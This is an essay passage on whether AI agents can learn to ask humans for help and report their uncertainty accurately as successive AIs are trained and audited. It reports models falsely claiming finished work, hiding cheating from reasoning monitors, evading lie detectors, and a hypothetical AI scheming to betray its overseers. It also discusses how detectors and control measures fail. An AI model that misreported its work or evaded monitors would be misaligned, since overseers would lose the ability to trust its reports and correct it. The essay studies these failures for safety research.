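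The company can therefore begin each stage with an agent that asks about nearly everything, and let it ask less often as evidence comes in. It can also stop at any stage. If the agent handles multi-file changes well but nobody can tell whether it asks about design at the right times, the engineers can keep making the design choices themselves. Greenblatt suggests a similar division of labour, in which people make the strategic decisions until later AIs can do so safely.

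But Greenblatt also warns that asking people may eventually be too slow. He imagines AIs that work at perhaps fifty times human speed, so that one waiting an hour for an answer loses the equivalent of fifty hours of human work. A company whose competitors let their AIs act alone would be under pressure to lower the threshold. The engineer may also need more than ten minutes, because she can answer a query about time zones from memory but might have to read for a day before she can say anything useful about a design. If she answers without reading, she may do no better than the agent, and then, as Shaikh showed, there is no point in asking her.

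### An imperfect start can be good enough

The arguments so far depend on overseers finding and correcting the AI's faults. Christiano adds that the right kind of AI would help them. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built it correctly, fix their mistakes, and stay informed about what it is doing. Corrigibility includes asking for help when in doubt.

Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that an AI ordinarily prefers to build other AIs that share its own preferences. If it has a slightly distorted idea of what its overseers want, it will pass the distortion on, and the next AI may add another. A corrigible AI instead prefers to build AIs that share its overseers' preferences. It may not know exactly what these are, but it knows the overseers would want it to understand them better, so it works to remove the distortion. Developers need only get close enough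 at the start for this process to begin. Christiano describes such AIs as occupying a broad "basin of attraction", meaning a range of starting points that all lead towards the same result. He compares a series of them to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, so that a small stumble does no harm.

Suppose the coding agent is still ten points too confident about billing code when the company asks it to help train its successor. If it cares only about finishing tasks, it has no reason to mention billing, and the successor may inherit its overconfidence. If it tries to keep the engineers informed, it might point out that nobody has ever tested it on billing code. It can do this without knowing it is overconfident, as long as it knows the engineers would want to hear about the gap.

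Christiano does not consider an AI safe in this way if it accepts correction only because it shares its overseers' long-term aims, since even a slight difference in those aims could give it a reason to resist. He also concedes that some small changes to an AI's mind would still lead to disaster, so designers have to make those changes unlikely. His argument mostly concerns situations like those in training, and he says a learned tendency to accept correction does not protect against its own failure in unfamiliar ones. He suggests adversarial training for these situations, using cases chosen to make the AI fail. This exception is awkward for deferral because unfamiliar situations are often where an AI most needs to ask its overseers.

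In 2025 Clymer used a similar image to explain why errors need not build up along his chain. A ball rests at the bottom of a bowl. Each step to harder work nudges the ball, and it rolls back as the AIs notice and correct their errors. A hard enough nudge would send it over the rim. He suggested keeping a varied population of AIs, which would tend to fail in different ways and so could catch each other's faults. Clymer said he did not know whether the picture was accurate. But he argued that capable AIs could investigate the question at least as well as human researchers could, so handing the work to them might still reduce the risk, even if the absolute risk remained high.

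Greenblatt's version is the "Basin of Good Deference", where "deference" means handing over to AI. AIs are in this basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs they build are more so. The standard is higher than for Christiano's basin, because an AI could sincerely want correction and still ruin the project through bad judgement, for example by building a much more capable successor before anyone knew how to make it safe. Redwood Research proposes, as a reasonable target, AIs whose judgement and research ability match those of top human experts. Greenblatt would hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, partly because weaker AIs are easier for people to oversee.

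For most of the essay he sets aside what may be the largest obstacle by assuming that developers have separately dealt with scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing power for its own ends. He also assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data and that the AI does not behave differently when it recognises a test. Even then, he says it is unclear how the basin works, how easily AIs would end up in it, and "whether this is real". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, and tentatively gives AIs that start well inside it a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over outside dangers. If no such basin exists, people could still hand some tasks to AIs, but not the task of making later handovers safe.

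Staying in the basin also takes effort. Greenblatt compares the work needed to keep AIs aligned and wise at a given level of ability with the work needed to reach that level. The safety work might be negligible by comparison, or it might take ten times as much effort. In the second case, for every week the software company spent making the agent more capable, it would need ten weeks of tests, audits and retraining before the next step. The procedure might then work but be too slow for anyone to follow.

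Researchers have mostly used argument to develop the idea of an AI that accepts correction. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand its faults and fix them. An AI that resists correction would have reasons to interfere with that work. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no experiments had followed from his proposal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a more formal way to turn almost any goal into a version that accepts updates through approved channels, with no loss of performance. The method uses predictions of the reward an AI would receive if it could block updates without penalty. Accepting updates would help with steps 4 and 6 of the procedure, since the agent would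 not resist retraining, but it would not by itself lead the agent to volunteer that nobody had tested it on billing code.

### From handing over to asking

Clymer and Greenblatt ask when people can stop checking an AI's work and rely on its judgement. An AI that defers sends some decisions back to people, so their conclusions do not apply to it directly. The coding agent can be far less able than a top engineer, as long as it knows the limits of its ability. Greenblatt's 90% is an estimate of whether very capable AIs could manage the dangers of advanced AI, not of how often such an AI would fail to ask when it should. Much of his case for handing over also depends on a race in which the alternatives are worse. That might be a good reason to rely on an AI that is not very trustworthy, but it does not make the AI's uncertainty reports more accurate.

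The argument from small steps applies here almost unchanged, because an agent's calibration can go wrong on unfamiliar work just as its other behaviour can. The argument that an AI might help to correct its successor also applies, if willingness to be corrected includes being open about doubt. Since the engineers rely on an older agent's judgement in the audits of step 3, Greenblatt's assumptions apply to that auditor. It must not be scheming, and it must behave as well when the engineers depend on it as it does in tests.

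Greenblatt also proposes a kind of experiment that could show how far an AI's behaviour depends on the quality of its oversight. Developers would deliberately weaken the oversight in training, then measure the AI's behaviour on tasks where better checks are available. The software company could train three copies of its agent on the same work. Engineers would judge the first copy with full access to the code, the second from test results alone, and the third from the agent's own summaries. Using cases where it knows the truth, the company would then count how often each copy failed to defer when it should have. If the rates were 2%, 3% and 12%, the agent would apparently have learned to ask almost as well from test results as from full review, but much less well from its own summaries. The company could repeat the experiment on harder work to see whether the gaps widened. Greenblatt does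 not expect such measurements to give clear results, and developers would still have to extrapolate from them to work that nobody can check.

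## The case that errors in reported uncertainty compound

Greenblatt's experiment would count missed deferrals on cases where the company knows the truth. Critics of step-by-step training worry about cases where missed deferrals can't be counted because nobody knows the truth. They argue that a small error in one AI's uncertainty reports can go unnoticed, remain after correction and pass to the next AI, while the work keeps getting harder to check.

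Most of the case assumes only honest error, in which an AI tries to report its doubts accurately but gets them wrong. One argument assumes strategic misreporting, in which an AI deliberately understates its doubts, perhaps so that people will let it act alone.

### A missed deferral leaves no mark

When the coding agent makes a change it should have asked about, the log records it like any other completed change. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes a month on its own and should have asked about 50 of them. If the engineers check 200 at random and judge every one correctly, they still have a better than one-in-three chance of finding none of the 50. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to check nearly 600, which at an hour each would take almost four engineers working full time.

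Counting the agent's questions doesn't help much, because an agent asks fewer questions whether it is learning its job or becoming overconfident.

The engineers can, however, test for missed deferrals instead of waiting for them to turn up. They can plant 100 tasks in the agent's work that they know it should ask about, and count how often it asks. If it asks about 93, they can estimate that it misses about 7% of deferrals on tasks of that kind. But they can't test for a danger they haven't thought of, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises a planted task.

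### Correction removes the mistakes people can see

Suppose the agent faces 100 cases in which it should ask and acts alone in all of them. Given enough time, the engineers can recognise 80 of these missed deferrals. The other 20 involve dangers they don't know about. They retrain the agent until only 4 of the 80 remain, but the training doesn't address the 20 they can't recognise.

The agent has improved, missing 24 deferrals instead of 100. But the engineers used to see four-fifths of its missed deferrals and now see only one-sixth. They find 4 of the 24 and may well conclude that the agent is ready for harder work.

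Something similar may already happen in practice. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt describes giving long, difficult projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, or played down problems in their work. They were most likely to skip tricky parts when nobody could immediately see whether they had done them. Greenblatt thinks the main cause is training on hard-to-check tasks, where graders reward work that looks good. In his experience, AIs' ability to make such work look good was improving faster than their ability to do it.

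He gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would become much rarer within a year on tasks like his. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, such as ones where human experts often disagree. This is one researcher's experience with models that Anthropic has since superseded, and he says he pushes AIs closer to their limits than most users do.

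Encouragingly, when Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. The coding agent might likewise admit doubts it hadn't volunteered if the company asked about them after every change. Asking would reveal only the cases where the agent could recognise that it should have deferred.

Training against one mistake can also correct others. An agent that learns to ask before changing untested code may start asking about some of the 20 cases whose dangers the engineers didn't know about. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) suggests a way to encourage this. (CoT, or "chain of thought", is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) When an AI judge finds bad behaviour, it describes what went wrong at several levels of generality. Developers then draw a principle from the description and train the model on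 that principle.

For the change to how the system stored addresses, the principle might be "ask before changing the format of data that untested code may read". The essay predicts that this would teach less concealment than a simple penalty, but presents the prediction as a judgement rather than a finding.

### Blind spots can pass to the next generation

Suppose the older coding agent learned mostly from programs that one person uses at a time, and never learned that a program can fail when two people edit the same record at once. When the company uses it to audit a newer agent, it doesn't flag changes that carry this risk. The engineer reviews only the changes the older agent flags, so the company treats the newer agent's silence about the rest as justified and rewards it. The newer agent learns not to raise questions about such changes, and later audits its own successor by the same standard.

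Yudkowsky compared Clymer's plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. In his comparison, the people with an IQ of 60 would somehow end up truly in charge of a government and receive honest reports from it. Clymer accepted the comparison but would replace "controlling" with "creating". He agreed that the humans at the start could not restrain the AIs at the end. Each AI would have to trust the one it had built to build the next. A mistake about what counts as safe could therefore spoil every later stage, even if no AI in the chain meant any harm.

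People disagree about whether an AI can be better aligned than the one that judged it. In an online discussion of using each generation of AI to judge the next, a critic expected the new model to be at most as well aligned as its predecessor, and probably less. A defender of the idea thought alignment could either improve or worsen. It could improve because a more capable model is better at finding situations in which an AI would misbehave, so developers can train its successor on a wider range of them.

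For deferral, the answer seems to depend on why the older agent missed the danger. If it read too few files, a more capable auditor that reads them all may find what it missed. But if it believed that passing a test with one user was enough, a more capable auditor with the same belief would read every file and still approve the change. As with the hospital's two AIs, correcting a shared belief requires outside evidence, such as a failure when a thousand customers log in, or an AI that learned a different standard.

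Another commenter on Clymer's post objected to using many copies of a weaker AI to do more capable work. Some calculations have to run in sequence, so ten experts with three months each cannot always do what one expert could do in six. If the copies work one after another, each can pass on only a little of what it has learned. Developers could avoid this problem by dividing the work into tiny pieces, but combining safe pieces does not in general produce a safe whole. The commenter added that Ought, a research organisation, had tried roughly this approach years earlier and it had not worked at all.

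Deferral can fail in the same way. One copy of the coding agent changes a form so that customers can leave their phone number blank. Another writes a program that sends every customer a text message. Each copy sees only its own file and has no reason to ask, but together the two changes will make the program fail.

Engineers deal with this in any large program by testing the finished system and making somebody responsible for how the parts fit together. But that person or AI has to understand the whole task, so the company can't rely entirely on checkers that are much less capable than the work requires.

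### Capability may grow faster than the means of checking it

Inherited errors would matter less if checks improved as quickly as AIs did. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or almost sevenfold growth each year.

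METR warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. METR also says that it measures some models late and skips others because its capacity is limited.

If the trend continued, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to about 110 hours in one year and 760 hours (nineteen working weeks) in two. To test whether an agent asks for help at the right times on tasks that long, developers would need many such tasks and would have to know when the agent should ask. People might have to spend months on each task.

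Longer work may still be possible to check despite METR's ceiling, since a program that takes a month to write may pass or fail its tests in a minute. METR can also add longer tasks, and it has already enlarged its collection once. But its tests fell behind the models even though it chooses tasks that somebody can score. A company that has to judge whatever its agent produces will probably find it harder to keep up.

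Defenders of bootstrapping can answer that it also improves the checkers, since each agent that passes its tests becomes an auditor. This works only if AIs get better at finding faults as fast as they get better at producing work with hidden faults.

Greenblatt's experience gives some reason for doubt. In the Redwood Research essay, he reports that a separate copy of a model gave reasonable reviews of fairly simple work. On harder projects, the reviewer sometimes believed a model's account of its own work and wrongly concluded that the model had succeeded. The company could respond by holding the agent back until the checks were good enough for harder work, and the argument then depends on whether the company could wait that long.

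### When an AI hides its doubts on purpose

An agent that misreports its doubts may be doing so in good faith, or it may be understating them because questions delay its work and it wants the engineers to leave it alone. The engineers can't tell which from a single false report. As *Misalignment classifiers* points out, the same wrong answer may be deception or a mistake.

Some cases fit neither category well. Greenblatt doubts that the models he used were sabotaging their work or pursuing coherent goals of their own. He thinks training rewarded a jumble of habits that made their work look successful, and a tendency to find excuses for it.

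Several of the replies to the critics assume that the agent isn't trying to defeat the checks, so engineers need to know whether that is true. An honest agent that is overconfident about real changes will probably be overconfident about similar planted ones, but a strategic agent can ask whenever it suspects a test. Small steps help with honest error because an agent's accuracy tends to change gradually as the work gets harder, whereas a strategic agent can choose when to change its behavior. Clymer gives the example of an AI that plans to do six-month tasks safely and then betray its overseers when they let it build its successor.

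Yudkowsky thought an AI able to imitate him would already be dangerous, so Clymer's plan would fail at its first step. Clymer said this might well happen by default, and that preventing it was the main problem for human researchers. He hoped they could detect any plan to betray them in the AI's thinking.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, asked what Clymer would do after detecting scheming thoughts in an AI. Habryka thought that training the AI not to have them would probably just make it better at scheming. Clymer suggested using one detector to check whether training against another had really removed the behaviour, and trying different methods until something worked. Habryka replied that developers mostly won't know whether they have made progress or have only trained away the signal their detectors pick up. He thought some kinds of trial and error could still work,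 but only if people constantly guarded against fooling themselves.

In the software company, the signal might come from a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activity and estimates how unsure it is. Suppose the agent reports 95% confidence in a change, but the classifier detects serious doubt. The engineers could penalise such gaps in training. The agent might then learn to report its doubts, or its internal activity might shift until the classifier no longer detected them. Training changes the network in whatever way lowers the penalty, and hiding the doubt can lower it just as well as reporting it. The agent could therefore become harder to read even if it had no wish to deceive anyone.

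*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes experiments with conflicting results. In one, researchers at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped making it obvious in its reasoning.

FAR, a research organisation, used lie detectors that read a model's internal activity. In one kind of reinforcement learning, when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or when training kept the model close to an honest starting point, the model lied less than 25% of the time. A company that relied on this result would need to know what share of lies its detector caught, and it could measure that only on lies it already knew about.

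### Using a detector to reject AIs

Matt MacDermott replied to Habryka that developers should use a detector to decide which AIs to keep, but should not train on it. He makes the argument in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. Suppose developers have a list of training methods, and a method chosen at random produces a misaligned AI 90% of the time. They also have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail.

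If developers trained 1,000 AIs and tested them only at the end, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. An AI that passed would therefore have a 50% chance of being aligned. So the developers can discard each AI that fails and try another method until one passes. If they instead penalise failure during training, and a misaligned AI needs only a slight change to pass, the chance that a passing AI is aligned probably stays at about 10%.

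MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a sentence. The test works well until someone puts up a poster offering a million pounds for a translation of that sentence, because people who speak no French then look up the answer.

He accepts that a weak detector doesn't help much. If 1% of AIs are aligned, and aligned AIs are twice as likely to pass the test as misaligned ones, an AI that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. Several decent detectors could do as well as one very good one, as long as they were independent.

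The 50% figure also depends on the methods succeeding or failing independently. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, calls this assumption very unrealistic because the methods come from the same community and face the same underlying difficulties.

As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first AI passes the test, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance. If two fail before one passes, the chance is about 1%. The developers should trust a pass less with each AI they discard, although they will probably be more eager to accept it.

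Developers may not be able to discard many AIs that fail the test. In MacDermott's example they would have to train five or six on average before one passed, and in the reply's hypothetical each training run costs $10 billion. According to the reply, training on the detector is sometimes the better choice. If this made the test useless but raised the share of aligned AIs from 10% to 60%, developers would do better than the 50% they could get by rejecting failures. Training on the detector might raise the share by shaping each AI before it was capable enough to fake the result.

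The software company faces the same choice. When it retrains its agent on the missed deferrals that an audit found, it is training against a detector. This may be the right way to correct honest overconfidence, but afterwards a clean result from the same kind of audit is weaker evidence that the agent asks when it should.

The company could run another audit and keep its findings out of training. But if both audits rely on similar AIs, training against one may weaken the other. A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposed measuring this by training a model against one of several detectors and seeing how much worse the others became at finding the bad behaviour that remained.

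## Does asking for help learned on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

Critics and defenders of step-by-step training agree that overseers can teach an AI to ask for help on cases the overseers can check. They disagree about whether it will also ask on cases the overseers can't check. The software company's agent may have learned to ask about time zones and old billing scripts, but the company also needs it to ask about database designs, where it may take six months to find out that it should have asked.

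Nobody can directly measure whether asking for help carries over to uncheckable tasks, because nobody knows when the model should have asked. Researchers can instead train a model on one kind of checkable task and test it on another. The results depend a good deal on whether the training taught the model to notice missing information, to weigh its doubt against the drawbacks of asking, or to judge its own accuracy.

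### Noticing that something is missing

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents ask for help when a task leaves out something they need. Annotators planted 1,131 gaps in 150 software changes and 150 database queries, usually three to five per task. About 42% of the gaps were missing facts, such as a query that asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% were ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining 22% were contradictions, such as a request about northern Californian schools that named southern ones.

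The agent could call a tool named ask_human, which used a second language model to compare the agent's question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question was about one of them, the tool supplied the missing fact. Otherwise it replied that the question was irrelevant. The agent could rarely pass a task by guessing, because the annotators rejected gaps with an obvious default answer and kept a task only if models without the tool passed it at most 5% of the time.

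Trinh and colleagues scored the agent's questions on recall, the share of gaps it asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that were about a real gap. Low recall means many missed deferrals, and low precision means many needless questions. The overall score is the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall and 8% precision, so it scores only 14.5%.

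The table shows the share of tasks each model passed within three attempts, first when it was given all the information it needed and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

| Model | Queries, information supplied | Queries, must ask | Software, information supplied | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
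| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These pass rates understate how well the models ask, since missing a single gap is enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the queries and 35% of those in the software tasks. GPT-5.4 asked about 23% and 27%. Newer models can improve quickly. GPT-5.5, which Trinh and colleagues added to their results, asked about 55% of the gaps in the software tasks and passed 32% of those tasks, compared with a pass rate of 1.3% for GPT-5.4.

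The agent found most of the gaps only as it worked. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it could read just the task description. The software company would therefore learn little by asking its agent for doubts before the agent starts work.

Some agents noticed a problem and still didn't ask for help. The researchers sorted failed attempts by cause, and one group consisted of 20 query failures in which Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 8 of these, it submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong, although it could have asked. The GPT models more often went wrong earlier, by forming a false belief about the task and never noticing the gap.

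### What the agent learned from planted gaps

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that was rewarded. The model received 0.3 for each question about a planted gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of the gaps it had found.

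These numbers encourage the model to ask. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 at once and 0.25 at the end, or 0.55 in total, while a wasted question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a gap is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. This bias toward asking is sensible if missed deferrals do much more harm than needless questions.

Trinh and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and kept 30 tasks of each kind for testing. Both copies improved in recall, precision and pass rate on new tasks of the kind they had trained on. Each also improved on the other kind, though by less. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve on its own, not just rules of thumb about databases or software.

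This is the most direct evidence so far that asking for help can carry over, and it counts against the idea that the habit is limited to the subject it was trained on. But the paper plots the gains without giving numbers, and with 30 test tasks of each kind, one task changes the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

The two kinds of task also shared the same rules for which gaps the annotators could plant and the same tool for asking about them. Every task contained several gaps, so the agent never saw one where it should have asked nothing. It could have improved on both kinds by learning that every task has gaps, usually undefined terms or contradictions. That lesson would help the software company's agent, but it would help less on a job whose instructions were complete and whose danger lay in an old script.

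The researchers had planted every gap and could check each question against a list, so the reward covered only gaps that somebody already knew about. If the agent asked about a real problem that the annotators had overlooked, the tool marked the question irrelevant and the agent lost 0.1. The judges at Yudkowsky's imagined foundation did the same when they marked down the question about 2050. Such penalties were probably uncommon here, because the annotators reviewed each task several times. They would be more common in design work, where the engineers couldn't write a complete list of gaps.

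The gaps were also missing facts that a person had. The researchers chose tasks that good models could usually do once they had those facts. An agent that has all the facts may still reason badly about them, so to ask for help at the right times it also has to know how far to trust its own reasoning.

### Learning the rule without knowing one's own doubt

An experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separates these two abilities. The model predicted a recorded human decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. The prompt usually included a line about how predictable the case was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of loan applicants with a credit score above 700.

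When an error cost four times as much as a question, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, chose the lower-cost option 62% of the time. Telling it the costs and letting it reason at length raised this to 78.8%. The researchers then trained it on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the prompt and apply the cost rule step by step. The examples covered hotel bookings, loans and the moderation of online comments, with errors costing between 2 and 50 times as much as a question.

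After this training, the model chose correctly in every test on film recommendations, a subject the examples had never covered. This is a clear case of a lesson carrying over.

The researchers then removed the line about accuracy and tested the model on hotel bookings and loans, two subjects it had trained on. It chose correctly about 84% of the time. Its arithmetic was still correct, but it used accuracy figures it had made up.

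Even the 84% overstates the model's ability, because at some cost ratios it can choose correctly without a good estimate of its accuracy. If an error costs 50 times as much as a question, the model should ask unless it is more than 98% sure, so asking is nearly always right whether its true accuracy is 60% or 90%. If an error costs only twice as much, the model should act whenever it is more than 50% sure, and nearly any estimate leads to the right choice. The estimate matters most between these ratios. At the familiar threshold of 75%, where an error costs four times as much as a question, a model that invents an estimate of 80% will act on every case. The trained model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at that ratio, about as well as the untrained model had done when it could read the accuracy in the prompt.

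The cost rule is the same for loans, films and databases, so a model can learn it wherever overseers can check its work. But the model's accuracy differs from one kind of work to the next, and somebody has to measure it. Developers can't just subtract a fixed amount from models' confidence, because models don't always overrate themselves. Across 304 combinations of a model and a kind of case, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 201, or 66%. Four of the eight models were overconfident on at least three-quarters of the kinds of case, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident on most.

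For work it can check, the software company could avoid the problem by measuring the agent's accuracy and putting the figure in the prompt. The prompt would then show that the agent gets 60% of time-zone queries right and should ask for help with them. The engineers have no such figure for database designs, so the agent has to rely on its own uncertainty to decide when to ask.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

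Developers can try to train that sense of doubt directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It loses nothing by guessing, and it earns the same whether it is sure or not. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the model state its confidence as well and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

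reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 60%, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it reports 95%, it scores almost 1 when right but −0.90 when wrong, and the average falls to 0.24. Whatever the model's chance of being right, it scores highest on average by reporting that chance accurately.

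Even with the penalty, a model gains by looking for the answer most likely to be right, because a model that is right with probability p and reports p earns p² on average. It could make its confidence perfectly accurate by giving an absurd answer and reporting 0%, but it would earn nothing.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so uncertainty was often warranted. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

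Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) later used the same reward with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained it on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematical questions and eight of general reasoning questions. The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

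| Study | Training | Gap on the kind of question trained on | Gap on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | None | 53 | 40 |
| | Reward for right answers only | 37 | 46 |
| | Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 3 | 21 |
| Wang and colleagues | None | 34 | 47 |
| | Reward for right answers only | 32 | 52 |
| | Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 14 | 31 |
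| | The same, after a preparatory stage | 9 | 18 |

Some of the benefit clearly carries over, but much of it is lost. In both studies, rewarding only right answers made calibration on other subjects worse, while rewarding accurate confidence made it better. Damani and colleagues removed nearly all of the calibration gap on familiar questions but only about half of it on unfamiliar ones. They acknowledge that the error on new subjects is often still high in absolute terms, and that the model may give high confidence to several answers that contradict each other.

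If a 21-point gap were all overconfidence, an agent that asks for help when it is less than 75% confident would act without asking whenever its true chance of being right was above 54%.

The company could correct a constant bias, as long as the agent was still less confident about its wrong answers than its right ones. Researchers measure this by the probability that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. In the first study, the figure was 69% on familiar questions and 68% on unfamiliar ones, so the model ranked its answers about equally well on both, but not very well. In the second study, it fell from 82% to 69%. An agent that ranks its answers this poorly has to ask for help many times when it doesn't need it to avoid most of its errors.

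### Why stated confidence barely moves

Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the confidence that models express before this training starts. They sampled answers from three open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 50%, even though the models were often wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does, so a model that almost never reports 30% confidence can rarely learn that 30% would have been a good report.

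The trained model therefore reported only a few confidence levels, all high. Between an easier set of mathematical problems and a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1%, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. The model had trained on mathematics, so an agent can become overconfident even within its own field when the work gets harder. This is a problem for bootstrapping, because every step leads to harder work.

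The preparatory stage in the table addresses this. The researchers had the untrained model answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then trained it on example answers with stated confidence levels. If the answer was right, the stated confidence was halfway between the success rate and 100%; if it was wrong, it was halfway between the success rate and 0%. They chose the examples so that low and high confidence appeared equally often. The model already used the whole confidence scale when reinforcement learning began. The gap on general reasoning fell from 31 points to 18, which was still twice the gap on mathematics.

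If a model hardly ever asks for help, that may make it slow to learn to ask. Developers could give it examples of good questions first, but they would need to know which questions were good.

Larger models may not solve the problem either. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven open models on school science questions and on questions designed around common misconceptions. The largest model was 28 times the size of the smallest. Larger models were better calibrated because they got more answers right, which brought their accuracy closer to their stated confidence, and not because they expressed more doubt. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. If larger systems behave the same way, good calibration on easy work is weak evidence of good calibration on work they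 find hard. This is a conjecture about the leading commercial models, which are far larger than any Shen tested.

### Reading doubt from disagreement

A company can run its agent several times on the same task and check whether the answers agree, instead of relying on the agent's stated confidence. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with others on 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions, using up to 20 models. Stated confidence had no correlation with accuracy in models tuned to follow instructions, and some models trained to reason at length did slightly better. But agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated.

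In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to state its confidence calibrates how it reports doubt but does not change its underlying uncertainty. They found that a model trained with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* gave different confidence figures for answers that meant the same thing. In their method, the model answers each question eight times during training. It earns a reward for right answers, a further reward when right answers agree with the others, and another when wrong answers disagree. After training, wide disagreement among the model's answers to a question is a sign that it may be wrong.

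Training three models on one set of questions also improved their calibration on three other sets, but by amounts that varied greatly from model to model. On the set they trained on, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell by 62% to 67%. On the other sets, it fell on average by 55% for Qwen, 22% for Mistral and 15% for Llama.

Comparing a model's repeated answers is an attractive way to decide when it should defer, because disagreement can reveal doubt that nobody taught the model to report. The company could have its agent choose a database design ten times and call an engineer if the choices differed. But designs are harder to compare than the numbers and multiple-choice answers in these tests, and ten runs cost ten times as much as one. Repetition also can't reveal a false belief that all ten runs share, as in Cohen's example of colour vision.

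### Guarantees and the cases they cover

The engineers can use test results to put a statistical upper limit on the agent's error rate. Suppose they randomly sample 29 actions from those where the agent's confidence was above some threshold, and all 29 are correct. If the error rate on such actions were 10% or more, the chance of this happening would be at most 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. The engineers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on these actions is below 10%.

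Shen uses an exact version of this calculation that allows for some errors in the sample. The method also requires stronger evidence when developers try many thresholds and keep the best, since one of them might look good by luck. It selects the lowest threshold at which the guarantee holds, so that the model can answer as many questions as possible on its own. If no threshold qualifies, the model has to pass every question to a person.

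With 200 questions to set the threshold and an error limit of 20%, only 3 of the 22 model-test combinations qualified. None qualified at a limit of 10%. At the 20% limit, the best model could answer 99.8% of the science questions on its own, with 8.1% errors, and 43.6% of the misconception questions, with 14.2% errors. Larger samples would have helped, as would models whose confidence better predicted their errors.

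Shen then took the confidence thresholds that had kept five models within the 20% error limit on the science questions and applied them to the misconception questions. All five models exceeded the limit, with error rates between 21.3% and 50.6% on the questions they answered. Rescaling each model's confidence for the new test helped some of them, but one still had an error rate of about 50%, because rescaling doesn't change which answers a model is more confident in. If a model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, rescaling can't separate them.

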